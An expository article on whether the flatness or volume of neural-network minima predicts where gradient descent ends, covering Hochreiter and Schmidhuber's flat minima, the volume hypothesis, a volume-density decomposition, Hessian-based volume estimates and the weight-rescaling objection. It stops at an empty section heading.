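# Flatness of minima as a measure of how likely gradient descent is to reach a solution, and the reparameterization objection

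## Flat minima, volume and the chance that training ends at a given solution

The flatness of a minimum describes how slowly a neural network's error rises as its weights move away from a point where the error is low. Researchers have used flatness since the 1990s to explain why some trained networks perform well on data outside their training set. Some also use it to predict which solution training will reach, arguing that flat minima occupy more volume than sharp ones, so training should end in them more often.

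A neural network computes a function that depends on numbers called weights. Each setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. The loss measures how badly the network does on its training data, and a minimum is a point where no small change in the weights lowers the loss. Gradient descent, the standard way to look for a minimum, starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random sample of the training data, which takes less computation but makes the path noisier. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, give the curvature around a minimum in different directions. They are large where the loss climbs steeply and near zero where it hardly changes. A network generalizes if it also does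 well on new data.

A large network usually has far more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many weight settings reach the same low loss. These settings can behave differently on new inputs, and AI safety researchers ask which of them training reaches because some may be unwanted. In *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues consider a case where a simple solution that the designers did not intend sits in a broad low-loss region, while the intended but more complex solution sits in a narrow one. Google DeepMind researchers raise a related worry in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that several goals can be consistent with the rewards a system received in training, and that inductive biases (tendencies, not dictated by the data, to favour some solutions) determine which goal carries over to new situations.

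### Flat minima and short descriptions

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, gave the idea its best-known form. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which every weight vector gives a small error and nearly the same outputs. To measure such a region they centred a box on a weight vector, with edges parallel to the weight axes, and made the box as large as they could while the network's outputs stayed within a small tolerance. Half the edge length along weight i, written Δwᵢ, tells how precisely someone would have to state that weight. The volume of the box is the product of its edge lengths:

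V = ∏ 2Δwᵢ

The number of bits needed to write down the weights is, up to a constant that is the same for every box,

−∑ log₂ Δwᵢ

which is the negative logarithm of the volume, again up to a constant. The coding scheme behind this is simple. A sender starts with the whole interval of values that a weight may take and cuts it in half again and again, writing 1 or 0 each time for the half that contains the weight, until the remaining piece fits inside the tolerated range. Suppose that the interval is 64 wide. If the network tolerates a shift of 1 in either direction, the sender needs about 5 halvings. If it tolerates only 1/128 in either direction, the sender needs about 12. For a thousand such weights the difference is about 7,000 bits.

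The argument that networks whose weights take few bits to describe generalize well relies on the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model of a data set is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the model and the corrections needed to recover the data from it. If two networks fit the training data equally well, their corrections are equally long, so the better model is the one whose weights take fewer bits to describe.

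Hochreiter and Schmidhuber supported this with a Bayesian argument. Picking weights at random gives each function the network can compute some probability, and that probability is high for a function whose weights lie in a large flat region. If the functions people want to learn follow the same distribution, flat networks have the lowest expected test error. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber chose this prior rather than deriving it. They granted that no method could improve on plain reduction of the training error if every target function were equally probable, but argued that real problems seem to have solutions of low algorithmic complexity, meaning solutions that a short program can produce. The case for flatness as a sign of good generalization depends heavily on that claim.

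They also built an algorithm, flat minimum search, which adds a penalty for small boxes to the training error. They tested it on networks with 20 hidden units that learned from 200 noisy points to tell whether a coordinate was positive. No method can get below 9.27 percent error on this task. Ten networks trained by flat minimum search ended 0.00 to 0.25 percentage points above that limit, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 points for ten trained by ordinary gradient descent. The task is small, but flat minimum search did better in all ten pairs.

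The result concerns a method that deliberately seeks flatness, so it is not evidence that ordinary gradient descent ends in flat places. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber thought that it does not. They considered a substitute for their algorithm that would take less computation, running ordinary gradient descent from several random starts and keeping the flattest result, but rejected this because, they wrote, steepest descent "runs away from flat ranges in weight space". This was a brief remark in their notes on limitations, but it means that the work people most often cite for flat minima does not support the idea that training lands in them because they are large.

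### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments that use flatness to predict where training will end tend to conflate three claims. The generalization claim is that flat minima do better on new data than sharp ones. The geometric claim is that flat minima have more volume. The landing claim is that gradient descent ends in a minimum with probability proportional to its volume. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued for the generalization claim, made the geometric claim part of their definition of flat minima, and rejected the landing claim for ordinary gradient descent.

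Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, separate the flat minima hypothesis, which is the generalization claim, from the volume hypothesis, which combines the geometric and landing claims. The volume hypothesis says that gradient descent is biased towards minima with large volumes and that these correspond to flat minima. Their experiments show that the generalization claim can fail while the other two hold. They trained networks on small and large parts of the same image data sets, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, and then measured the volume of every network's minimum in the loss landscape of the small part. A network trained on all the data also has a low loss on the small part, so it counts as a minimum there too. This minimum was sharper and had much less volume than those found by training on the small part alone, but the network classified new images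 far better. Training on the small part did not find this minimum.

This failure matters less than it may seem for predicting where training ends. That prediction depends on the geometric claim and the landing claim, but not on the generalization claim, because a large region may be easy to reach whether or not the networks in it generalize well. Fan and colleagues' image results fit the landing claim, but their results on other tasks were mixed. In a spiral classification problem and in modular arithmetic, they found cases where the minimum that training reached was smaller than the minimum from a larger data set.

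Flatter minima seem to occupy more volume, and the difference grows exponentially with the number of weights. Fan and colleagues note that a minimum twice as flat along each of N weights, meaning twice as wide, has 2ᴺ times the volume. For a network with a million weights, that is a factor of about 10 to the power 301,000. But this calculation is about width, and researchers also define flatness in other ways. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, lists several definitions, including the volume of the region below a loss threshold, the largest rise of the loss within a ball of fixed radius, and the trace or the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and concludes that none is commonly agreed on. Curvature at a point and the width of a region are related only under certain conditions, so the claim that small Hessian eigenvalues mean a large volume has to be checked against those conditions.

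The number of minima also matters. Fan and colleagues point out that a kind of solution can be common in weight space even if each minimum of that kind is small, as long as there are many of them. Comparing one flat minimum with one sharp minimum ignores how many there are of each kind.

### Regions, basins and landing probability

The claim that gradient descent is more likely to reach flatter minima involves two sets of weights that are easy to confuse, partly because the literature calls both "basins". A low-loss region is the connected set of weights around a minimum where the loss stays below a chosen threshold. A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training ends in a given low-loss region. A small low-loss region can have a large basin of attraction, much as a small lake can collect water from a large area of land, so the size of the region does not by itself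 determine how likely training is to end there. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) draw this distinction in a footnote in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*.

There are two ways to measure the volume of a low-loss region. Lebesgue measure extends ordinary length, area and volume to any number of dimensions, but the volume it gives is often infinite. The other way uses the initialization distribution, from which a training program draws the starting weights. Volume is then the probability that the starting weights lie inside the region, so it is always finite.

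Landing probability is the probability that training, started from the initialization distribution, ends in a given region or at a given function. Under plain gradient descent, each starting point leads to one end point, so the landing probability of a region equals the probability that the initialization distribution assigns to its basin of attraction. Under SGD, the same starting point can lead to different end points depending on the random order of the data, so the landing probability also averages over that order.

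Many separate regions of weight space can compute the same function, so the probability that training ends at a function is different from the probability that it ends in a particular region. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) identify a function by the labels that the network gives to a fixed set of test inputs. They assign two probabilities to each function that fits the training set perfectly. The first is the share that compute the function among random weight settings that fit the training set. The second is the share of training runs that end at the function, which they describe as a measure of the size of its basin of attraction. For any two functions, the ratio of the first probabilities is the ratio of their volumes, and experiments are needed to tell whether it matches the ratio of the second probabilities.

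### Splitting the landing ratio into volume and density

Scherlis and Belrose wrote down how the two ratios are related. Let A and B be two separate regions, both with low training loss, which may differ in how well their networks do on new data. Write μ₀(A) for the volume of A under the initialization distribution and P(A) for the probability that the weights lie in A after training. Define the mean density of A as

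D(A) = P(A) / μ₀(A)

This number tells how many times more often training leaves the weights in A than random initialization would have put them there. Rearranging gives P(A) = μ₀(A) × D(A). Doing the same for B, dividing and taking logarithms gives

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [μ₀(A)/μ₀(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)]

The log ratio of the probabilities that training ends in each of two regions is their log volume ratio plus their log density ratio. Scherlis and Belrose get a region's density from the distribution of the weights after t steps of training, relative to the initialization distribution and averaged over the region. Before the first step the two distributions are the same, so every density is 1 and the log density ratio is zero. Training then moves probability from the high-loss parts of weight space to the low-loss parts, which raises the density there above 1 but leaves the volume term unchanged.

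The equation is an identity that holds for any training method and any two regions with positive volume, so it cannot by itself support or refute a claim about gradient descent. It shows that the disagreement is about the density ratio. Inferring from a region's volume how likely training is to end there requires a claim about that ratio. Most arguments of this kind omit the ratio, which amounts to assuming that it is 1.

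Both regions must have low training loss. Otherwise, a working optimizer moves probability out of the region with higher loss, and the density ratio grows without limit for reasons unrelated to flatness. The initialization distribution must also give some probability to every region where training can end. If it gives none to A, the volume of A is zero and its mean density is undefined, even if every run ends in A. Gaussian initialization avoids this problem because it gives some probability to every region of positive size.

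### Two valleys on a line

A network with a single weight shows how large the density term can be. Suppose the starting weight is uniform on the interval from 0 to 10. The loss is zero from 0.5 to 2.5 and from 6 to 7. Everywhere else it slopes, rising to a peak at 3 and to the ends of the interval at 0 and 10. Gradient descent takes steps small enough that no run jumps over the peak.

A run that starts on a floor stays where it is, because the gradient there is zero. A run that starts on a slope moves down to the nearest edge of the floor below it. Runs that start to the left of 3 therefore end on the left floor, and runs that start to the right end on the right floor.

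| | Left valley | Right valley |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.5 to 2.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Volume (chance of starting on the floor) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Basin of attraction | 0 to 3 | 3 to 10 |
| Landing probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Mean density | 1.5 | 7 |

The left valley has twice the volume of the right, but training is more likely to end in the right valley, by 7 to 3. The left-to-right density ratio is 1.5/7, or about 0.21, and multiplying it by the volume ratio of 2 gives the landing probability ratio of 3/7, or about 0.43. In natural logarithms, the volume term of +0.69 and the density term of −1.54 sum to −0.85. The right floor is narrow, but runs that start on six units of slope end there, compared with one unit of slope for the left floor.

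Scherlis and Belrose show that, with a uniform initialization distribution, the description length of a region is the negative logarithm of the probability that initialization falls inside it, so a larger region has a shorter description. The left floor takes 2.3 bits to describe and the right floor takes 3.3 bits. By Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's reasoning, the left floor is the simpler solution, but most training runs end on the right one.

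No position of the ridge between these two floors makes the landing probabilities match the volumes. The probability of landing on the left floor is the ridge's position divided by 10, so a 2 to 1 lead for the left floor would need a ridge at 6.67, which is on the right floor.

The volume ratio also depends on the choice of loss threshold. Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance on both sides of the left floor and by 1/6 per unit on both sides of the right floor, so that it reaches 0.5 at the ridge and at both ends. At a threshold of zero, the regions are the floors themselves, 2 and 1 units wide. At a threshold of 0.1, the left region runs from 0.4 to 2.6 and the right region from 5.4 to 7.6, so both are 2.2 units wide. Just below 0.5, the regions fill their whole basins of attraction, 3 and 7 units wide, and the volume ratio equals the landing ratio. Changing the threshold can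 therefore reverse which region is larger, even though the network, its training and the landing probabilities stay the same.

Volume ratios in real networks are astronomically large, but that alone does not make such effects negligible. Take N independent copies of the two-valley problem, one for each of N weights, and add up their losses. Call the region where every weight is on its left floor the left region, and define the right region in the same way. The left region has 2ᴺ times the volume of the right, but training is (7/3)ᴺ times as likely to end in the right region. With 100 weights, the left region is about 10³⁰ times as large, and training is about 6 × 10³⁶ times as likely to end in the right one. Adding dimensions increases both the volume ratio and the density ratio. Real networks are not made of independent copies, and in them the density ratio could well grow more slowly than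 the volume ratio, but this would have to be shown.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose use "volume hypothesis" for the general idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of different regions are the main factor determining which networks gradient descent produces. They state several versions, with different claims about the density.

The strong version, also called Bayesian, is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. If ρ(θ) is the prior density at the weights θ, set by the initialization distribution, and L(θ) is the loss, then training ends near θ with a density proportional to ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ)). The ratio of mean densities between two regions with equal loss is then 1, so the chance of ending in each region is exactly proportional to its volume. For the two valleys, this wrongly predicts that training is twice as likely to end on the left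 floor as on the right.

Scherlis and Belrose find this version appealing because it implies that the architecture makes simple functions abundant in weight space, while the optimizer only has to lower the loss without favouring some low-loss weights over others. But they think the strong version is likely false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds suitable random noise to each SGD step, does sample from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. Ordinary SGD also fails to match the posterior within a single valley. For example, if a quadratic loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another, and the weights start as a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation 1, then after a time t of smooth gradient descent the cloud's widths are e⁻ᵗ and e⁻⁴ᵗ. At t = 2 they are 0.135 and 0.0003, a ratio of about 400, whereas the posterior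 for the same loss, ignoring the prior, has widths 1 and ½. Random noise of equal strength in every direction would restore the right proportions, but SGD's noise is stronger in the steeply curved directions, so the proportions are still wrong.

Scherlis and Belrose's between-basins version compares valleys with one another and makes no claim about solutions within a valley. It holds that the total probability of training ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the total prior measure of the neighbourhood that contains it. Whether this claim could be false depends on what "neighbourhood" means. Elsewhere in the same work, they define it as the set of weights that a straight line from the trained network can reach without the cost passing a threshold. On that definition the claim could be false, and in the two-valley case it is. If the neighbourhood were instead the whole basin of attraction,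 the claim would be true of plain gradient descent by definition and would have nothing to do with flatness. The meaning of a result about this form of the volume hypothesis therefore depends on which of the two neighbourhoods was measured.

The most modest version, which Scherlis and Belrose endorse as reasonable, is that for suitable choices of regions the volume term stays larger than the density term even at the end of training. This allows a density ratio well away from 1. This version also fails in the two-valley case, where the volume term is 0.69 and the density term is 1.54. That toy example shows that the hypothesis can fail, but not how often it fails in networks that people train. Scherlis and Belrose say that the evidence does not yet confirm or refute any specific version.

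Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use the term "volume hypothesis" for the claim that, among weights with zero training error, those that also do well on new data fill a large volume. They note that Scherlis and Belrose and Fan and colleagues instead define it in terms of the volume of regions with low training loss. They also doubt that volume is a basic explanation, because whether a network generalizes depends on the test data as well as the training set, so the volume of generalizing solutions is not a property of the training problem alone. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to compute simple functions, and treat any large volume of generalizing solutions as a consequence. Experiments that compare random sampling with gradient descent have given conflicting results, which Pakman and colleagues attribute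 partly to the amount of training data.

### The running example

The two valleys have no curvature on their floors, and they compute nothing. A slightly richer case serves for the measures that follow. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity. The weight x multiplies the input and the weight y multiplies the result, so the network multiplies its input by xy. Train it on a single example, with input 1 and target 1, and let the loss be half the squared error:

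L(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)²

Josz calls the same expression without the factor ½ the simplest neural network. The loss is zero wherever xy = 1, so the minima form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. Every point on the curve gives the same function, multiplication by 1.

The loss is below a threshold ε when xy differs from 1 by less than √(2ε). For ε = 0.005, this means xy is between 0.9 and 1.1, which gives a strip around each branch. At a given positive x, the strip is 0.2/x wide in the y direction. Adding up these widths from x = 1 to x = X gives an area of 0.2 × ln X, which grows without limit as X grows. The low-loss region therefore has infinite Lebesgue volume, as Josz notes for this loss, although it becomes very thin. Its volume under a Gaussian initialization distribution is finite, because large weights are improbable. The loss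 at the origin is ½, so for any threshold above ½ the two strips join through the origin into one region.

The line x + y = 0 separates the basins of attraction of the two branches. Under gradient descent with very small steps, x + y changes at the rate −(xy − 1)(x + y), which is proportional to x + y itself, so the sum never changes sign. Training that starts with x + y above zero ends on the positive branch, and training that starts with x + y below zero ends on the negative branch. If the initialization distribution is symmetric around the origin, training reaches each branch with probability one half. The two strips also have equal volume, so volume correctly predicts the relative probability of reaching each branch, but only because of the symmetry.

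Sharpness varies along a single branch. At the minimum x = 1, y = 1, raising y by 0.1 increases the loss to 0.005. At the minimum x = 10, y = 0.1, the same change increases it to 0.5, so the second point is much sharper by this test. Yet multiplying x by 10 and dividing y by 10 turns the first minimum into the second without changing the function. This is the basis of the best-known objection to flatness measures. The landing probability of the function is 1, since every run that ends on the curve gives that function. The landing probability of a particular stretch of the curve, such as the part with x between 1 and 2, depends on the initialization distribution and on the path that training takes from each start.

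## Computing volume from curvature

The Hessian puts a number on how much sharper the minimum (10, 0.1) of the running example is than (1, 1). For a loss L with n weights, it is the n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. At a minimum θ* the gradient is zero, so a small step δ changes the loss by approximately

L(θ* + δ) − L(θ*) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvectors of H are n perpendicular directions in weight space. A step of length s along the i-th eigenvector raises the loss by about ½λᵢs², where λᵢ is its eigenvalue. In the running example, the Hessian at a minimum has rows (y², 1) and (1, x²), and its eigenvalues are x² + y² and 0. The nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 points along the curve of minima, where the loss stays the same.

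### Four sharpness numbers

A large network has as many eigenvalues as weights, so researchers usually reduce them to a single number. According to *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025), the field started with the largest eigenvalue, λmax, and now mostly uses the trace, the sum of all eigenvalues. If every weight receives an independent random shift with variance σ², the loss rises on average by ½σ² times the trace. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) adds the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues, as another popular measure. Its logarithm, the log-determinant, is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues.

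Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise of the loss within a distance ρ of the minimum. The worst step of that length points along the steepest eigenvector, so

max L(θ* + δ) − L(θ*) over |δ| ≤ ρ ≈ ½ρ²λmax

With ρ = 0.1, this approximation gives 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1). The exact value at (1, 1) is 0.0107, because the loss is not quite quadratic. Josz notes that one version in the literature divides the rise in loss by one plus the loss. Sharpness-aware training methods are designed to lower worst-case sharpness.

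Worst-case sharpness requires only values of the loss, while the other three measures require second derivatives, which can miss differences in flatness or fail to exist. Josz gives the loss x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, whose minima are all the points with x₂ = 0. The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at every minimum, but the fourth-order term makes the loss rise faster around minima further from the origin, so only the origin is flattest. He also gives a small network with a ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. Its loss, (x₂ReLU(x₁) + x₃ − 1)², has no Hessian at minima where x₁ is 0 and x₂ is not.

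### The volume of a quadratic valley

Suppose that the loss really is quadratic around a minimum and that every eigenvalue is positive. Write uᵢ for the distance moved along the i-th eigenvector. The loss exceeds its minimum by at most ε wherever

½(λ₁u₁² + … + λₙuₙ²) ≤ ε

This region is an ellipsoid. Its half-width along direction i is rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ), the distance at which that direction alone uses up the whole allowance. Dividing each uᵢ by rᵢ turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1, whose volume is π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, so that Γ(n/2 + 1) equals (n/2)! when n is even. Undoing the division multiplies the volume by every half-width, which gives

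V = π^(n/2)/Γ(n/2 + 1) × (2ε)^(n/2) / √det H

The volume depends on the eigenvalues only through their product, the determinant. Zhang and Spall (2026) use the same formula in *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix* for the region of parameter values that remain plausible given a data set, and they choose sensor positions that make that region small.

For two minima A and B of the same network, with the same ε, the volume ratio V(A)/V(B) is √(det H(B)/det H(A)), because the other factors cancel. The ratio does not depend on ε, but it did for the two valleys on a line because those were not quadratic.

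Neither the largest eigenvalue nor the trace determines this ratio. Take one minimum with curvatures 100 and 0.01 and another with curvatures 2 and 2:

| | Curvatures 100 and 0.01 | Curvatures 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 2 |
| Trace | 100.01 | 4 |
| Worst-case sharpness at ρ = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Determinant | 1 | 4 |
| Half-widths at ε = 0.005 | 0.01 and 1 | 0.071 and 0.071 |
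| Area of the low-loss region | 2πε | πε |

The first minimum is far sharper by the largest eigenvalue, the trace and worst-case sharpness, but its region has twice the area. The region is narrow in the steep direction, but its length in the flat direction more than makes up for that.

The trace does give a lower bound on the volume. The product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are all equal, so det H is at most (trace/n)ⁿ, and the volume is at least that of a ball with the average curvature in every direction. A small trace therefore guarantees a large volume, but a large trace does not imply a small one, since one steep direction can produce it.

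### The effect of dimension

A region that is 1 percent wider than another in each of a million directions has 1.01 to the power 1,000,000 times the volume, or about 10^4321. Each curvature only has to be about 2 percent lower to produce that extra width. Differences in curvature too small to notice in the trace can therefore produce enormous volume ratios, and so can measurement errors. An error of 1 percent in a log-determinant of 10,000 is an error of 100, which changes the computed volume by a factor of e⁵⁰, about 5 × 10²¹. Even when the computed ratio between two volumes is this large, measurement error could have reversed which one appears larger.

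The quadratic approximation is also less reliable in high dimensions. Shrinking a million-dimensional ellipsoid by 1 percent in every direction leaves about 10^−4365 of its volume, so almost all of the volume lies near the surface. A quadratic formula that holds only close to the minimum is therefore accurate in almost none of the region. The problem is worst in the flattest directions. At ε = 0.01, a direction with curvature 0.000001 has a half-width of 141, while single weights in trained networks are usually far smaller than 1. The loss would have to stay quadratic over that whole distance.

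### Zero eigenvalues and the Occam factor

If any eigenvalue is zero, the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. Every minimum of the running example has a zero eigenvalue, so the formula gives infinity for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and the ratio of their volumes is undefined. The true Lebesgue volume is also infinite there, but a zero eigenvalue does not always imply infinite volume. For example, the loss x⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, but its low-loss region is only 2ε^(1/4) wide. Measuring volume at such degenerate minima requires information about the loss beyond its second derivatives.

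With squared error and a perfect fit, each output for each training example contributes at most one direction of nonzero curvature, so a network with more weights than training outputs must have zero eigenvalues. A network with a million weights that fits 60,000 images with 10 outputs each has at most 600,000 such directions, and so at least 400,000 zero eigenvalues. Many of the other eigenvalues are tiny. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, describe earlier work on small two-layer networks, in which almost all eigenvalues were near zero and the number of large outliers was roughly one less than the number of classes. They found that much of this pattern, though not all of it, holds in networks with more than ten million weights.

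Bayesian statistics offers a repair, which comes from the problem of choosing between models. The evidence for a model is the probability that it gives to the observed data, averaged over the prior, which is the distribution that the model assumes for its weights before the data arrive. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, computed this average with the Laplace approximation, which replaces the peak of likelihood times prior by a Gaussian with the same height and curvature. The result is

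evidence ≈ P(D | w*) × P(w*) × (2π)^(n/2) / √det A

where D is the data, w* is the most probable weight vector, and A is the Hessian of the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior. The first term says how well the best weights fit the data. MacKay called the rest the Occam factor, a term he credited to Gull, because it penalizes models that need finely tuned weights.

With a single weight and a uniform prior, the Occam factor is the width of the peak divided by the width of the prior. The negative base-2 logarithm of that ratio is the number of bits that describe the weight in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's coding scheme. With many weights, MacKay interprets the factor as the ratio of the volume accessible to the model after the data arrive to the volume accessible before. Apart from the constants, the factor contains the same 1/√det as the ellipsoid formula.

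The difference is that A includes the curvature of the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/α for each weight, it adds α to every eigenvalue, and the Occam factor becomes

exp(−½α|w*|²) × ∏ √(α/(λᵢ + α))

where λᵢ now stands for an eigenvalue of the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood, summed over all training examples. A direction with zero curvature contributes a factor of 1, because the data have not narrowed it at all. A very steep direction contributes about √(α/λᵢ). No direction contributes infinity.

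The prior can also reverse a ranking. If the curvatures in the table are eigenvalues of the Hessian of the negative log-likelihood and α = 1 (a prior standard deviation of 1), the product of square roots is 1/10.1 for the minimum with curvatures 100 and 0.01, and 1/3 for the minimum with curvatures 2 and 2. The first minimum had twice the area of the second, but if the two are equally far from the origin, it now has less than a third of the second's volume because the prior cuts off most of its long flat direction. The ranking flips at α ≈ 0.031, a prior standard deviation of about 5.7. The natural prior for a claim about which minimum training reaches is the initialization distribution, and a volume ratio computed with another prior does not measure how likely training is to reach each minimum.

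The Laplace approximation can give a finite but inaccurate answer. Suppose the running example has a prior standard deviation of 10, so that α = 0.01, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood. The prior favours small weights and leaves one peak on each branch, at x = y = 0.995 and at its mirror image. At each peak, A has eigenvalues 1.98 and 0.02. MacKay advises multiplying by the number of equivalent peaks, which here gives an evidence of 0.0995, leaving out the constant of the likelihood. Exact integration gives 0.039. The approximation is about 2.5 times too large because its Gaussian runs straight along the tangent to the curve of minima, while the valley bends away. This error is modest with two weights. The Gaussian was exact for MacKay's own interpolation models because they were linear in their weights, and he expected it to become more accurate for other models as data accumulate.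 Neither argument applies to a network with hundreds of thousands of directions that the data never determine.

Shoham and colleagues use the same regularized eigenvalues to compute a soft rank, the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) over all directions. MacKay called this sum the number of good parameter measurements. It counts how many directions the data determine and does not measure volume. With α = 1, the soft rank is 1.0 for a minimum with curvatures 100 and 0.01, and 1.33 for a minimum with curvatures 2 and 2. The first minimum is therefore flatter by soft rank, even though the Occam product gives it a smaller volume.

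### Obtaining curvature for large networks

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, which take 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Cholesky factorization, the standard exact way to compute its determinant, takes on the order of n³ operations for a network with n weights.

Most methods avoid writing the matrix down. If g is the gradient and v a fixed vector, then the gradient of the single number gᵀv is Hv, the product of the Hessian with v. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, point out that this costs the same as one ordinary gradient. Their open-source library builds three measurements from it:

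- Power iteration multiplies a random vector by H again and again. The vector turns towards the direction whose eigenvalue is largest in size, which yields λmax at a minimum.
- Hutchinson's method draws a random vector v of +1s and −1s and computes vᵀHv. The products of different entries of v average to zero and the squares are all 1, so the average over many draws is the trace.
- Stochastic Lanczos quadrature takes a random vector, performs perhaps 90 Hessian-vector products and condenses the results into a 90-by-90 matrix. The eigenvalues of this small matrix, suitably weighted, approximate the distribution of all n eigenvalues.

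Of these three, only the distribution of eigenvalues could determine a volume, and in practice it is usually too blurred near zero. Ghorbani and colleagues checked their method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for exact computation, and the estimated and exact distributions were almost identical after smoothing. But they smoothed with a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.003, which makes an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁴ look the same as one of 10⁻⁸, although the second makes the region a hundred times as wide in its direction. The method is also slow. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, a single random draw on the ImageNet data set took about half as long as training the network.

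The Lanczos method can estimate the log-determinant of H directly, because it equals the trace of the matrix logarithm of H. Zhang and Spall do this using only function values, not derivatives. In a test with 3,002 parameters, their method had an error below 1 percent and used 65 percent less peak memory than a basic estimator of the full matrix. It requires every eigenvalue to be positive and stops without an answer if the small matrix that the Lanczos method builds has a zero or negative eigenvalue. Their error bound also depends on how well a polynomial can approximate the logarithm between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, which becomes harder as the smallest approaches zero. Adding a prior helps with both problems by keeping the eigenvalues away from zero.

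Negative eigenvalues need separate treatment because training seldom stops exactly at a minimum. Ghorbani and colleagues saw the large negative eigenvalues vanish within the first 1 percent of training steps, but *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the Hessian of a deep network as generally having both positive and negative eigenvalues. A common substitute for the Hessian is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which comes from the first derivatives of the network's outputs and never has negative eigenvalues. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) splits the Hessian into this matrix and a remainder that comes from the outputs' second derivatives. The remainder is zero for a linear model, and with squared error it is also zero when the network fits its data perfectly.

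Approximations that need less computation keep only part of the matrix. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) lists several used for the Laplace approximation, including diagonal and low-rank ones, and warns that discarding curvature can leave some directions with exactly zero width. If those widths are used as they are, the computed volume is zero.

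A diagonal approximation keeps the curvature along each weight but ignores how weights interact. It underestimates the volume because the product of the diagonal entries is never smaller than the determinant. At (1, 1) in the running example, with α = 0.01, the diagonal product is 1.0201 and the determinant is 0.0201, which makes the volume about 7 times too small. A low-rank approximation overestimates the volume because it keeps only the largest eigenvalues and gives every other direction its prior width. If it drops a million directions that each have 1 percent of the prior's curvature, it inflates the volume by a factor of about 10^2161. A low-rank volume cannot be used to compare two minima without a bound on the dropped curvature. Methods that sample the loss around a trained network avoid the quadratic assumption but have sampling errors.

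## Testing a flatness measure by rescaling the weights

The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the running example compute the same function, although the nonzero Hessian eigenvalue at (10, 0.1) is 50 times larger. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that every network with a layer of ReLUs has such pairs of minima, and that moving between them can change the most common flatness measures almost arbitrarily. This suggests a test for any flatness measure, which is to rescale the weights in a way that keeps the function the same and compute the measure again. If the value changes, the measure is not a property of the function alone.

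### Why rescaling keeps the function the same

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α as well. This property is non-negative homogeneity:

φ(αz) = αφ(z) for α > 0

Take a network with one hidden layer, y = φ(x·θ₁)·θ₂, where θ₁ holds the weights going into the hidden units and θ₂ the weights coming out. Multiplying θ₁ by α makes every hidden output α times as large, and dividing θ₂ by α cancels this. The α-scale transformation

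T_α: (θ₁, θ₂) → (αθ₁, θ₂/α)

therefore changes the weights but not the output for any input. If the hidden units have biases (constants added to their inputs), these have to be multiplied by α too. A deeper network has one factor for each layer, and the function stays the same as long as the factors multiply to 1. Dinh and colleagues note that leaky ReLUs, maxout units and networks without any nonlinearity have the same property. The running example belongs to the last group, and T_α takes its minimum (1, 1) to (α, 1/α).

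Since the loss is the same before and after the transformation, differentiating twice gives the new Hessian in terms of the old one:

H(T_α θ) = D H(θ) D

Here D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for every weight in θ₁ and α for every weight in θ₂. Second derivatives between two first-layer weights are divided by α², those between two second-layer weights are multiplied by α², and those between a first-layer and a second-layer weight stay the same. Shrinking a layer makes the loss more sensitive to changes in that layer's weights, because a step of fixed length is larger relative to the weights.

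### What rescaling does to each measure

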